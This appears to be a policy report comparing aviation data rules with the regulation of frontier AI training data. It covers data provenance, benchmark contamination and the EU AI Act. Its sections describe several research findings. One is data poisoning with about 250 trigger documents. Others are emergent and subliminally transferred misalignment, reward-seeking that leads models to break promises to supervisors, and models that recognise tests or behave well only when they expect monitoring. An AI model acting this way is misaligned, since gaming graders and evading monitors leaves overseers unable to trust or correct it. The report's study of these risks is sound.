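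Developers can approximate how much each training example affects a model's behavior. The MobileLLM-R2 team used smaller stand-in models to estimate which examples would most improve the abilities it wanted, then selected training data accordingly. Rough scores are good enough for choosing data, because many small errors average out, but they are much weaker evidence of which examples led a model to give a particular answer. Even with exact scores, if a thousand pages teach the same falsehood, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a tiny score even though together they explain the mistake.

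Attribution could help an investigator find documents worth reading, but it isn't reliable enough to be a condition of approval. A traceability duty for frontier models should therefore cover the history of the data, which developers know how to record.

### Finding a few hundred bad documents

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and tried to make each one produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, which cut the poisoned share of tokens from 0.0035% to 0.00016%,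 but this dilution made no real difference to the attack.

The team found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Such a model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the poisoning.

Souly and colleagues tested only models much smaller than frontier models, and the behaviour they planted during pretraining was simple. In another experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. These results don't show that 250 poisoned documents would be enough for every model and every attack, but a regulator still can't assume that a larger corpus is safer.

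The result makes random inspection look very weak. Suppose an auditor checks 0.1% of a corpus that contains 250 bad documents. Each bad document has a 99.9% chance of escaping selection, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

A 0.1% sample of OLMo-2's 3.2 billion documents is 3.2 million documents. At a minute each, reading them would take about 53,000 hours, or 27 years of full-time work, and the auditor would still probably miss the attack. If the auditor recognised only half of the bad documents they read, the chance of finding one would fall to about 12%. For a 95% chance of including at least one bad document, the sample would have to be about 1.2%, or 38 million documents.

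Percentage limits have the same weakness. Even a rule that capped documents of unknown origin at 0.001% of the corpus would allow about 32,000 of them in a corpus of this size.

EASA defines data integrity as assurance that nobody has lost or altered the data since collection. A hash can show that a page is identical to the one the crawler saved, but it can't reveal whether an attacker poisoned the page before the crawl. Choosing a later point as the data's origin leaves more opportunities for tampering before the trail begins. EASA addresses deliberate poisoning in separate information security objectives, so it doesn't expect traceability alone to prevent it.

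Good records would still help in two ways, though both are inferences that no study here tested. Auditors could examine sources instead of individual documents, starting with sites that are new, changed shortly before a crawl or contribute many similar pages. This works only if the attacker leaves such a pattern. Records are more clearly useful after someone finds a poisoned page, because the developer can look up everything else from that source and identify which models trained on it, as an airline can find which of its aircraft contain parts from a faulty batch.

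### Keeping the test set separate

Objective DM-06 requires the training, validation and test sets to meet the DQRs on independence, and under DM-07-5 the developer checks that they do.

EASA expects stricter separation when the stakes are higher. For safety-related applications, it expects the developer to allocate the test set independently, with no data points shared with the training and validation sets. For low-criticality applications, it might accept some shared data. The test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data where real examples are hard to get, such as flight at the aircraft's limits. EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate a slower and more detailed simulation. Their test data can all come from that simulation because they are meant to reproduce it.

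Training and test data can contain nearly identical examples without having a data point in common, such as two photographs of one landing taken a tenth of a second apart. This is why EASA's definition also includes statistical independence, and why the runway camera's developer split the images by runway and landing. The equivalent for text would be to keep a test question and any translations, paraphrases or discussions of it out of the training data.

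Test data can leak into a frontier model's training set through the web, a problem that the aviation process mostly avoids. An aviation developer collects the data, divides them once and restricts access to the test portion. Many tests for language models are public benchmarks, and people post the questions online, discuss the answers and copy both into other data sets. The next web crawl collects this material, and it enters the training set unless the developer removes it.

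### How contamination distorts a score

Benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data, can raise a score without any improvement in ability. If a share c of the questions has leaked, the measured score is

S = c × (score on leaked questions) + (1 − c) × (score on new questions)

Suppose 20% of a test's questions have leaked, and a model gets 95% of those right but only 60% of the others. Its score is 67%, which overstates its ability on new questions by seven points.

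Contamination has been a known problem for years. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that OpenAI had tried to remove test material from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of it in. Retraining would have cost too much, so they estimated the effect instead. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured contamination from outside by writing new problems that matched a popular public benchmark in style and difficulty, then testing models on both sets. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the public questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. The leading models of the time showed little sign of this, so high scores are not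 necessarily inflated.

Newer ways of selecting data add to the risk. The MobileLLM-R2 team chose training examples by their estimated benefit to particular abilities, and used benchmarks to rank possible data mixtures. *MobileLLM-R2* explains that this kind of selection skews the data towards the target tests, and that any leaked questions would bias the choice of mixture and the team's predictions of performance. The team therefore treated decontamination, the removal of test material, as a separate step.

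Removing every leaked question would still not make those benchmarks independent in EASA's sense, because a developer who uses a benchmark to choose between mixtures is using it as a validation set. If 20 versions of a model are equally good and each takes a 1,000-question test on which its true score is 60%, chance alone gives each result a standard error of about 1.5 points. If those errors are independent, the best of the 20 results would be nearly three points too high on average. The inflation would usually be smaller in practice because similar models tend to fail on the same questions, but the developer would still need a fresh test to measure the chosen version fairly.

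For regulation, it matters whether leaked test data makes a model look more dangerous or safer than it is. Leaked questions from a test of dangerous knowledge make it look more dangerous, which may cost the developer money but errs on the side of caution. Leaked prompts from a test of refusals are worse, because the model may learn to refuse those prompts while still answering similar ones, and the developer would then have a good score for a safeguard that doesn't work. This is an inference from how contamination works, but it suggests that independence should be strictest for tests that developers use to show that a model is safe.

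### Letting outsiders look for overlap

Anyone can search an open training corpus for a test question. An index like OLMoTrace's would show whether the exact wording appears, in which document and at which stage of training. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model, and the public summaries of training data required by law describe sources too broadly to look up a single question.

The developer could run the search itself, but an outside tester would then have to hand over the questions, and a secret test would no longer be secret. An inspector with confidential access to the index could run the search without showing the developer the questions. The developer could also give the tester a Bloom filter, a compact table that shows whether an item is probably in a collection without storing the item itself. The developer would enter every 13-token passage of its corpus, and the tester could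 then check the questions privately.

With a false alarm rate of 1%, a Bloom filter needs about 9.6 bits per item. For a corpus of 36 trillion tokens, its size would be at most

36 × 10¹² × 9.6 / 8 bytes ≈ 43 terabytes

A 50-token question contains 38 overlapping passages of 13 tokens. If the question had leaked word for word, all 38 would match, while a new question would usually produce at most one false match. Nobody appears to have proposed this as a regulatory tool, and developers would have reason to object, because the same table would let authors check whether their books were in the corpus.

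Searching for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations. An inspector could also compare meanings, as the MobileLLM-R2 team did to find near-duplicates, but would have to choose a similarity threshold and read the borderline cases. Some matches will also be innocent. Liu and colleagues found that a step in their model's answer to a competition problem, working out that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appeared word for word in the post-training data. That step is ordinary arithmetic, so the match doesn't show that the model had seen the problem.

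Testers can avoid much of this by writing new questions after the developer has finished collecting data, as Zhang and colleagues did. The developer then only has to provide a reliable record of when collection ended for each stage of training, including post-training, which may continue for months after pretraining. But once a tester sends the questions through the developer's service, they are in its logs, and they may end up in the next model if the developer trains on user conversations. A duty of independence would therefore have to cover those logs and require the developer to keep a record showing that it had excluded the testers' accounts from its training data.

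## Abilities and behaviour that a data specification does not predict

A developer could trace every document, keep its test data separate and cover a declared domain, and still not know what the finished model will do. Discussions often merge three claims: that abilities appear suddenly as models grow, that nobody can predict them from the training data, and that training on a narrow task changes behaviour on unrelated ones. The evidence for each differs, and the claim about narrow training poses the biggest problem for data rules.

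### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict such an ability. For example, GPT-3's accuracy on short arithmetic problems stayed near zero until the model had about 13 billion parameters, then rose steeply.

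Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps often come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is

p¹⁰ = 0.1% at p = 0.5, 11% at p = 0.8, and 60% at p = 0.95

As a model's accuracy on each token improves steadily, its score on a test that accepts only perfect answers stays near zero and then jumps. More than 92% of the emergent abilities found in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

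This reply makes abilities easier to forecast, but it doesn't make the jumps harmless. Some dangerous tasks are also all-or-nothing. A ten-step attack that works 60% of the time is much more dangerous than one that works once in a thousand attempts, even if each step improved gradually.

### Forecasting from models instead of data

Developers can now forecast some abilities before they train a large model. Meta's Llama 3 team used small models to estimate how computing power affects the probability a model gives to correct answers, and then how that probability affects the model's test score. Their forecast for a science test spanned a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power and was only slightly too low. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained small models directly on a task so that the ability would appear in smaller models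 than it otherwise would. In some cases they could then forecast the ability in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

Newer work forecasts the effects of reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* borrows an idea from population genetics and models the change in a behaviour over one batch of training as

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here θ measures the model's tendency towards the behaviour, π is how common the behaviour was before reinforcement learning, Ā is the extra reward it earns, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. The developers fitted the constant on a single run. A related equation then predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, accounting for about 62% of the variation. The developers used the predictions to design filters and changes to the reward that suppressed bad habits such as unnecessary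 formatting.

All these forecasts start from a trained model rather than from a description of the training data, such as an ODD or a list of sources. They also cover only abilities and habits that someone has already thought to measure. Researchers can predict some abilities, but a regulator that approved a data specification would still not know which abilities it was approving.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

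Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) described a more awkward problem in their paper *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When they then asked the model about subjects unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave advice that could injure the user.

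The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the team selected because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. This suggests that the model learned from the assistant's apparent bad faith as well as from the code.

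A content filter for violence or weapons would find nothing in this data, but a security scanner would flag much of the code. Other training sets are harder to object to. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studies several, including one in which the assistant only expresses unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The effects vary between data sets, so a rule can't treat every odd preference as a hazard.

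Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one version of each open model on secure code and another on insecure code, using two random seeds (numbers that set the chance elements of training). They measured the difference between the versions because any fine-tuning can weaken safety training a little. GPT-4o again became misaligned, and its largest change was 23 percentage points, on a test of deception. Among the open models, two showed the effect with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither. The two models that showed it with both seeds had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67). A developer who tests a data set on a small model may therefore miss the problem.

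The class exercise version of the insecure code data may not be a dependable control either. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the original model gave no misaligned answers. After training, 1.8% to 5.3% of answers were misaligned with ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8% with the "educational" version. Four of the six results for ordinary insecure code were statistically compatible with no effect, but none of the educational results were.

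Schreiber and Goldstein regard the misalignment as an avoidable result of training for too long. On average, their models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint, or saved version, before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, the developer could have stopped in time and kept at least 90% of the benefit. Stopping in time, however, requires testing each checkpoint on subjects unrelated to the training data, because the developer cannot tell from the data when to stop.

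### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A security scanner can catch insecure code. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found a case in which there seems to be nothing to catch. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls.
2. They asked it to continue lists of random numbers, and threw away any reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
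3. They fine-tuned a "student", which started as the same model but never saw the instruction about owls, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

The student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The team then repeated the experiment with a teacher that training on insecure code had made misaligned, and removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the data. Students of that teacher gave misaligned answers in up to about 10% of cases, compared with less than 1% for the control models.

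Part of the explanation is mathematical. Let d be the change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher. Let J describe how the original model's outputs on number lists respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original's by roughly J·d. A student that starts from the same weights and takes a small step of size α to imitate the teacher moves by

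s = α Jᵀ J d, so s · d = α ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

A product of zero or more means that the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the lists are about. The result covers only one small step from a shared starting point, so it doesn't establish how much of a trait remains after a full training run.

Later experiments give conflicting evidence about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small addition to the model instead of all its weights. They also found that the effect depends heavily on context. One student, trained under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about its favourite animal when tested under the same prompt. When the prompt called it Qwen instead, the figure was 0.9%, below the original model's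 8.9%. The effect therefore looks fragile, but a tester who uses the wrong prompt would miss it.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the claim that LoRA is responsible. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher model, a student model with all its weights trained named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for one with the smallest possible LoRA addition. But other methods that restrain training had a similar effect, including penalties for moving far from the original weights. Training on more lists also strengthened transfer, provided the lists were new and not repeats. Feng and colleagues hypothesise that restraint favours simple solutions, and that a general love of cats is a simpler way to fit the lists than many small adjustments. Students with all their weights trained need far more data to acquire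 the trait, so its absence from a small experiment is weak evidence that it would be absent from a large one.

The hidden signal can also be in data other than numbers. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary requests while having a preference for something such as the United Kingdom. A language model that has been told the preference removes any answer with even a subtle hint of it, and the preference still transfers. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models could often find traces of the preference in this data later, so a better content check might stop some of the transfer. In *Mechanist* (2026), an image model drew bananas substantially more often after training on output from a teacher with a preference for bananas, although the training data contained no bananas.

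These experiments fine-tune a student on one teacher's output and little else. A frontier developer mixes model-written text with data from many other sources, and none of the results shows how much of a trait would still transfer from such a mixture.

### When the model produces its own data

The experiments on code and numbers used data sets that were finished before training began, but reinforcement learning has no such data set because the model learns from its own attempts during training.

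Lambert (2026) estimates in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that, on balance, reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pretraining, with agents practising in about a million environments. Beam's developers pretrained it on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 of the same chips for four weeks. The reinforcement learning used at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pretraining and produced more than 100 million attempts.

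The developer can store those attempts, which preserves some traceability. But an inspector can check whether they are complete or representative only after the model has learned from them, and a second run would produce different attempts. The inspector can examine the tasks in advance, but the tasks don't determine which strategies the model will discover.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, a strategy in which a model works out what its grader (the automated process that scores its output) will score highly, and does that instead of what its developers intended. When the grader gives high scores to the intended behaviour, reward-seeking and honest effort look identical, so no one can reliably tell them apart by examining the model's stored attempts.

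The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents in which the reverse is true. They then gave each copy a programming job that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

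| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader valued completion | Broke it when the grader valued honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely to follow the grader's style preferences during training. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

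These are intermediate checkpoints, not products. The invented documents may also have had side effects. On the earlier checkpoint, both sets made the model break fewer promises than before, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. The result may not generalise. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, and nobody has yet established which difference matters.

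### Why broader training may favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can spread a habit that no scoring rule mentions. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

Suppose 10% of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and 60% of those succeed, compared with 50% of the rest. The average success rate is 51% and the covariance is 0.009, so one round of selection raises the trait's share by 0.009 / 0.51, to 11.8%. If the advantage stays the same, the share passes 40% after ten rounds and 80% after twenty. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also make a trait that correlates with success more common, unless no attempt displays it to begin with. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science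 of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make traits spread, and reports tests of it across different reinforcement learning pipelines.

Training on more varied tasks is the obvious way to stop narrow tricks from working, and a completeness requirement would encourage it. However, *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

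For example, if a model made one million attempts split evenly across ten environments, it would have 100,000 attempts to learn the skills specific to each, but only 1,000 if there were a thousand environments. Guessing what the grader wants may help in every environment, so the model could practise it a million times in both cases.

In the essay's toy model, enough variety in the training environments lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it starts out very rare. The model assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over between environments at least as well as specific skills do. The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the division of all attempts into those that seek reward and those that don't. Useful general skills, such as checking one's work, should spread in the same way, so the argument does not support narrow training.

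Covering more environments in training may not improve safety by itself. Højmark and colleagues explain that a model that correctly guesses what each new grader rewards scores well on all of them, so training never penalises the guessing. If a regulator required broad training, it would make sense to require tests for reward-seeking at several checkpoints as well. This suggestion is an inference, and the tests are still new. Højmark and colleagues show that models, including GPT-5.5, recognise some versions as tests and choose accordingly.

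### What data evidence can still explain

A defender of data rules could answer that these failures are surprising only because developers know too little about their data. Some research supports this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces the effect of training on insecure code to patterns inside the model that correspond to characters, mainly a "toxic persona". Strengthening that pattern makes the model misbehave, and a little further training on harmless data can reverse the misalignment.

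In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for the origin of such patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. The data therefore helps to explain where the persona comes from, but a list of the documents' subjects would not have predicted the effect, because the format mattered too.

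Coverage also affects what reinforcement learning can teach. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a toy problem in which a key usually works but the agent sometimes needs to switch to a hammer. When 1 in 23 decisions in the pretraining corpus showed the switch, the agent learned to make it in nine out of ten runs. When the switch was too rare, reinforcement learning cut the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. A developer who wants a model to stop and ask for help in unusual situations might therefore need to show it examples of this before reinforcement learning starts.

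Auditors may even be able to detect subliminal signals, though not by reading the data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, computed how training on data with such signals would change a model's weights, and found that the change correlates with the trait they had given the teacher. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports largely recovering a teacher's hidden bias by training on the data it produced. In both cases the researchers had planted the trait themselves, whereas an auditor would not know which traits to look for.

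Traceability may be more useful here than any content check. Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student share a base model, although Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. A record of which model wrote each synthetic document would therefore identify the riskiest data even if every document looked harmless. If a teacher later turned out to be misaligned, the developer could find everything it had written.

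A regulator could also require a trial before each new post-training set is used on a frontier model. The developer would fine-tune a copy of the model on that set alone, then ask it questions on unrelated subjects. If 6% of answers were misaligned, 50 independent answers would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. If the rate were one in a thousand, the developer would need about 3,000 answers for the same chance. No source here proposes this as a rule. The copy would need to be large, given Schreiber and Goldstein's results, and the trial could miss effects that arise only when several data sets interact.

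### Sending surprises back to the safety assessment

Aviation regulators don't expect data requirements to prevent every surprise. EASA lists the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the main challenges its Concept Paper addresses, and it relies on several protections besides data requirements.

Some objectives concern derived requirements, which engineers add during development and which don't trace directly to anything the system's designers asked for. Suppose the runway camera's developer finds that the network misjudges distance in very low contrast, and adds a rule that the system must withhold guidance below a certain contrast level. The rule prevents one hazard but may create another, since pilots will lose guidance on hazy approaches. Under objective DA-08, the developer must show that it has passed all derived requirements to the engineers responsible for the wider system and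 its safety assessment. Under DA-09, it must show that it has validated them and determined whether they change that assessment.

For a frontier model, the equivalent would be to report any unplanned ability or habit to the people who assess the model's risks, and to reopen the assessment, which might show that the model had crossed a capability threshold. The reporting duty doesn't depend on a bounded domain, but working out the consequences partly does. Aviation's safety engineers know which aircraft function the component serves, whereas a model's developer has to consider every use people might make of the ability. Engineers also know that derived requirements exist because they write them, but somebody has to discover a model's new ability before it can be reported.

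### Detecting inputs outside the domain

EASA also expects the system to detect inputs outside its ODD or unlike its training data. Checking a declared range is simple, but detecting an unusual combination needs a measure of distance. A common one is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is a list of the input's features, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how they vary together. Suppose brightness and contrast vary independently, and an image is three standard deviations above average in brightness and four below average in contrast. Then D² = 9 + 16 = 25. If both features follow a bell curve, only one training image in a thousand would have a D² above 13.8, so the system would reject this image.

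This protection depends on a bounded domain more than any other does. A general-purpose model has no agreed boundary outside which it should refuse to work, and people often most want help with unusual requests. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of ChatGPT's 18 billion weekly messages would raise about 2.6 million false alarms a day. It would also miss the failures described above, because it examines only the input. In those cases the user asks an ordinary question, such as one about a favourite animal or what to do when bored, and only the model's answer is abnormal.

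A narrower detector could still identify requests within one hazard domain, such as attacks on industrial control systems. But as a classifier for known dangers, it could not recognise new ones.

### Monitoring in service

In aviation, records are kept while a system is in service, and incidents feed back into the safety assessment. The developer of the landing system knows roughly what the error should be in each set of conditions and can look for changes. Comparing performance with the ODD in this way requires knowing the ODD's boundaries, but a monitor can look for particular harmful actions, such as deleting a user's files without permission, without knowing them.

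Frontier services handle so many messages that rare faults appear quickly, which helps monitoring. A fault that appears in one message in a million has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in three million messages, which ChatGPT's users send in under two minutes. The monitor still has to recognise the fault, and users can run an open-weight model without a monitor.

Reward-seeking weakens this evidence, a problem with no close parallel in a runway detector. Højmark and colleagues count a deployed monitor as a grader, since a model can adjust its behaviour to what it predicts the monitor will approve. A model that behaves well when it expects to be monitored may therefore not do so when it expects no monitor.

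### Limiting what the system may do

Aviation also limits a learned component's authority. EASA's Level 1 covers systems that assist a person, and Level 2 covers systems that work in a team with a person. Level 3 covers highly automated systems, which Issue 02 leaves for later. The voice-recognition system that suggests a radio frequency can't tune the radio until the pilot confirms. If doubts remain about a learned component, a developer can add separate protection, such as a conventional backup that takes over when the component's output looks wrong.

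Limits on authority don't require the developer to anticipate every input or to know why a model behaves as it does. They can stop an agent from sending money whether its misbehaviour comes from insecure code, a teacher's hidden preference or a badly designed reward. This makes such limits the easiest of aviation's protections to transfer to frontier models.

Restricting an agent's tools limits its behaviour only if the remaining tools allow a bounded set of actions. Permission to read one folder is easy to define, but an agent with command-line access can do almost anything the computer can do. Asking a person to approve each command restores the limit only if that person understands the commands and has time to read them. Restricting tools also does not prevent dangerous advice, which a model can give without any tools.

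## What current laws and frontier safety frameworks require of training data

Under aviation's data rules, the developer must describe its data, show that they meet a quality standard and trace them to their source, and a regulator examines the evidence. AI laws outside aviation rarely include all of these requirements. Those that apply to frontier models mostly require a description, while the EU's broadest quality standard applies to particular uses of AI.

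### The EU's quality standard for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI largely by what people use it for. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan, along with safety components in areas such as transport.

The European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the Act's text as in force since July 2026, requires the training, validation and test sets for these systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The Commission's original proposal required data sets to be representative, complete and free of errors without qualification, and it is hard to imagine a large data set that would have met that standard.

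Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs in Portugal. Article 10 requires it to consider the geographical setting, so American CVs would be a poor basis. The company must address where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what it assumes they measure. It must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and for gaps in the data that would stop it from complying. If hardly any of the CVs belong to men, for example, it must identify and address the shortage.

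The intended purpose functions much like the ODD in aviation, but it is far less exact. EASA expects a range and a distribution for each parameter, whereas a provider can state an intended purpose in a sentence. The Act gives no figure for "sufficiently" representative. Article 10 covers where data come from and how they are prepared, but it doesn't require the provider to be able to reproduce the data set by repeating the preparation steps. The Act defines test data as data for an independent evaluation, but Article 10 doesn't limit how much the test data may overlap with the training data.

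European technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, but they are late. This is one reason the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus left Article 10 mostly unchanged, but it moved the permission to use sensitive personal data for detecting bias into a new article and extended it to providers of other AI systems and models.

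### Whether Article 10 can reach a frontier model

Article 10 applies to systems, not to general-purpose models. But the company in Portugal might build its software on a frontier model, and the Act does not specify whether the pretraining corpus then counts as part of the system's training data.

Article 10 can reasonably be argued to apply to the pretraining corpus, because the software's judgement of a CV depends on what the model learned in pretraining. The argument against is that nobody could say what it would mean for a web crawl to be complete for the purpose of hiring nurses. Article 10 also allows a combination of data sets to meet the standard together, so the company could say that its own fine-tuning and test data make up for whatever the corpus lacks. Both arguments are inferences from the text, and regulators or courts will have to settle the question.

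The Omnibus strengthened a related provision in Article 25 by adding breaches of it to the list of those that can lead to fines. The provision requires a company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the system's provider, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A hiring company could use the provision to ask a frontier developer about its training data. The developer could respond with a general description, or avoid the question by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

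### How the high-risk requirements enter aviation

The Act treats AI in aircraft differently from AI that screens CVs. It lists the EU's aviation safety regulation among the product laws to which Article 10 does not apply directly. Article 108 amends that regulation so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts rules on AI safety components. EASA prepares the technical material for those rules, including the proposal it published in November 2025, so Article 10 reaches aircraft manufacturers through the aviation rules.

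The original Article 108 did not cover some of the Commission's rule-making powers. The Omnibus added the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, on aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The European Parliament and Council call this a technical correction. The original amendments have applied since 27 July 2026, the day the Omnibus entered into force.

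A duty to take requirements into account is looser than a duty to apply them. The Commission must also respect the technical features of aviation and not interfere with its existing system of approvals and enforcement. But aviation may well get a more demanding version of Article 10 than hiring or credit will, because EASA has already turned words such as "complete" and "representative" into objectives that an inspector can check one by one.

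### What a general-purpose model's developer must disclose

A frontier developer has duties under Article 53 of the Act even if nobody puts its model to a high-risk use. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and include keeping technical documentation. The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) lists what this documentation must contain. The developer must give information on the data used for training, testing and validation, including their type and provenance and how it obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered them. It must also describe any methods it used to detect unsuitable sources.

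Annex XI sets no minimum for any of this, so a developer could accurately report that it did nothing to detect unsuitable sources. The amount of detail is also flexible, since the information need only be "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", according to *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex.

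The documentation is confidential. According to Taylor Wessing, another law firm, the developer provides it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter version, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces. This version also covers the type and provenance of the training data, so the Portuguese company would learn something about the data used to train the model its software is built on.

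The public gets a summary of the training data, which the developer must write on a form the European Commission issued in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic used this form for their summaries, which contain little about filtering for weapons knowledge. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the form's three parts: general information about the model and the amount of data, a list of sources, and some aspects of data processing, such as the removal of illegal content. The developer must name the large public data sets it used and disclose whether it trained on conversations with its users. For scraped data, it must give the names of its crawlers, the collection period and the top 10% of domains. If it trains the model on further data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

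The form works fairly well for people who want to know whether a model learned from their work, but it is much less useful for safety. If a crawl covered 20 million domains, the list would name only two million. An attacker who needs only a few hundred poisoned pages could put them on one of the small sites the list omits. Records also contain less when a company modifies another's model, because it has to summarise only the data it added and refer to the original summary for the rest.

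Since 2 December 2026, a new prohibition in the Omnibus has barred providers from marketing systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that could foreseeably and repeatedly generate such material, if the provider has no reasonable safeguards. The Omnibus lists data cleaning as one possible safeguard, alongside refusal training and output filters. The law specifies the result but not the method, so a developer may remove such material from its training data or prevent these outputs some other way.

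### The Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. The Omnibus states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and that following one does not create a presumption that a company has complied with the law. In aviation, by contrast, a manufacturer can satisfy the regulator by following an accepted means of compliance.

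The Code's transparency chapter contains a form that turns Annex XI into specific questions, such as whether data came from web crawling, users, licensed collections or other models. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This chapter is the closest the EU comes to linking a frontier model's training data with its dangers. It suggests reviewing the training data for signs of poisoning or tampering as one source of information about risk, and gives filtering and cleaning the data as an example of a safeguard.

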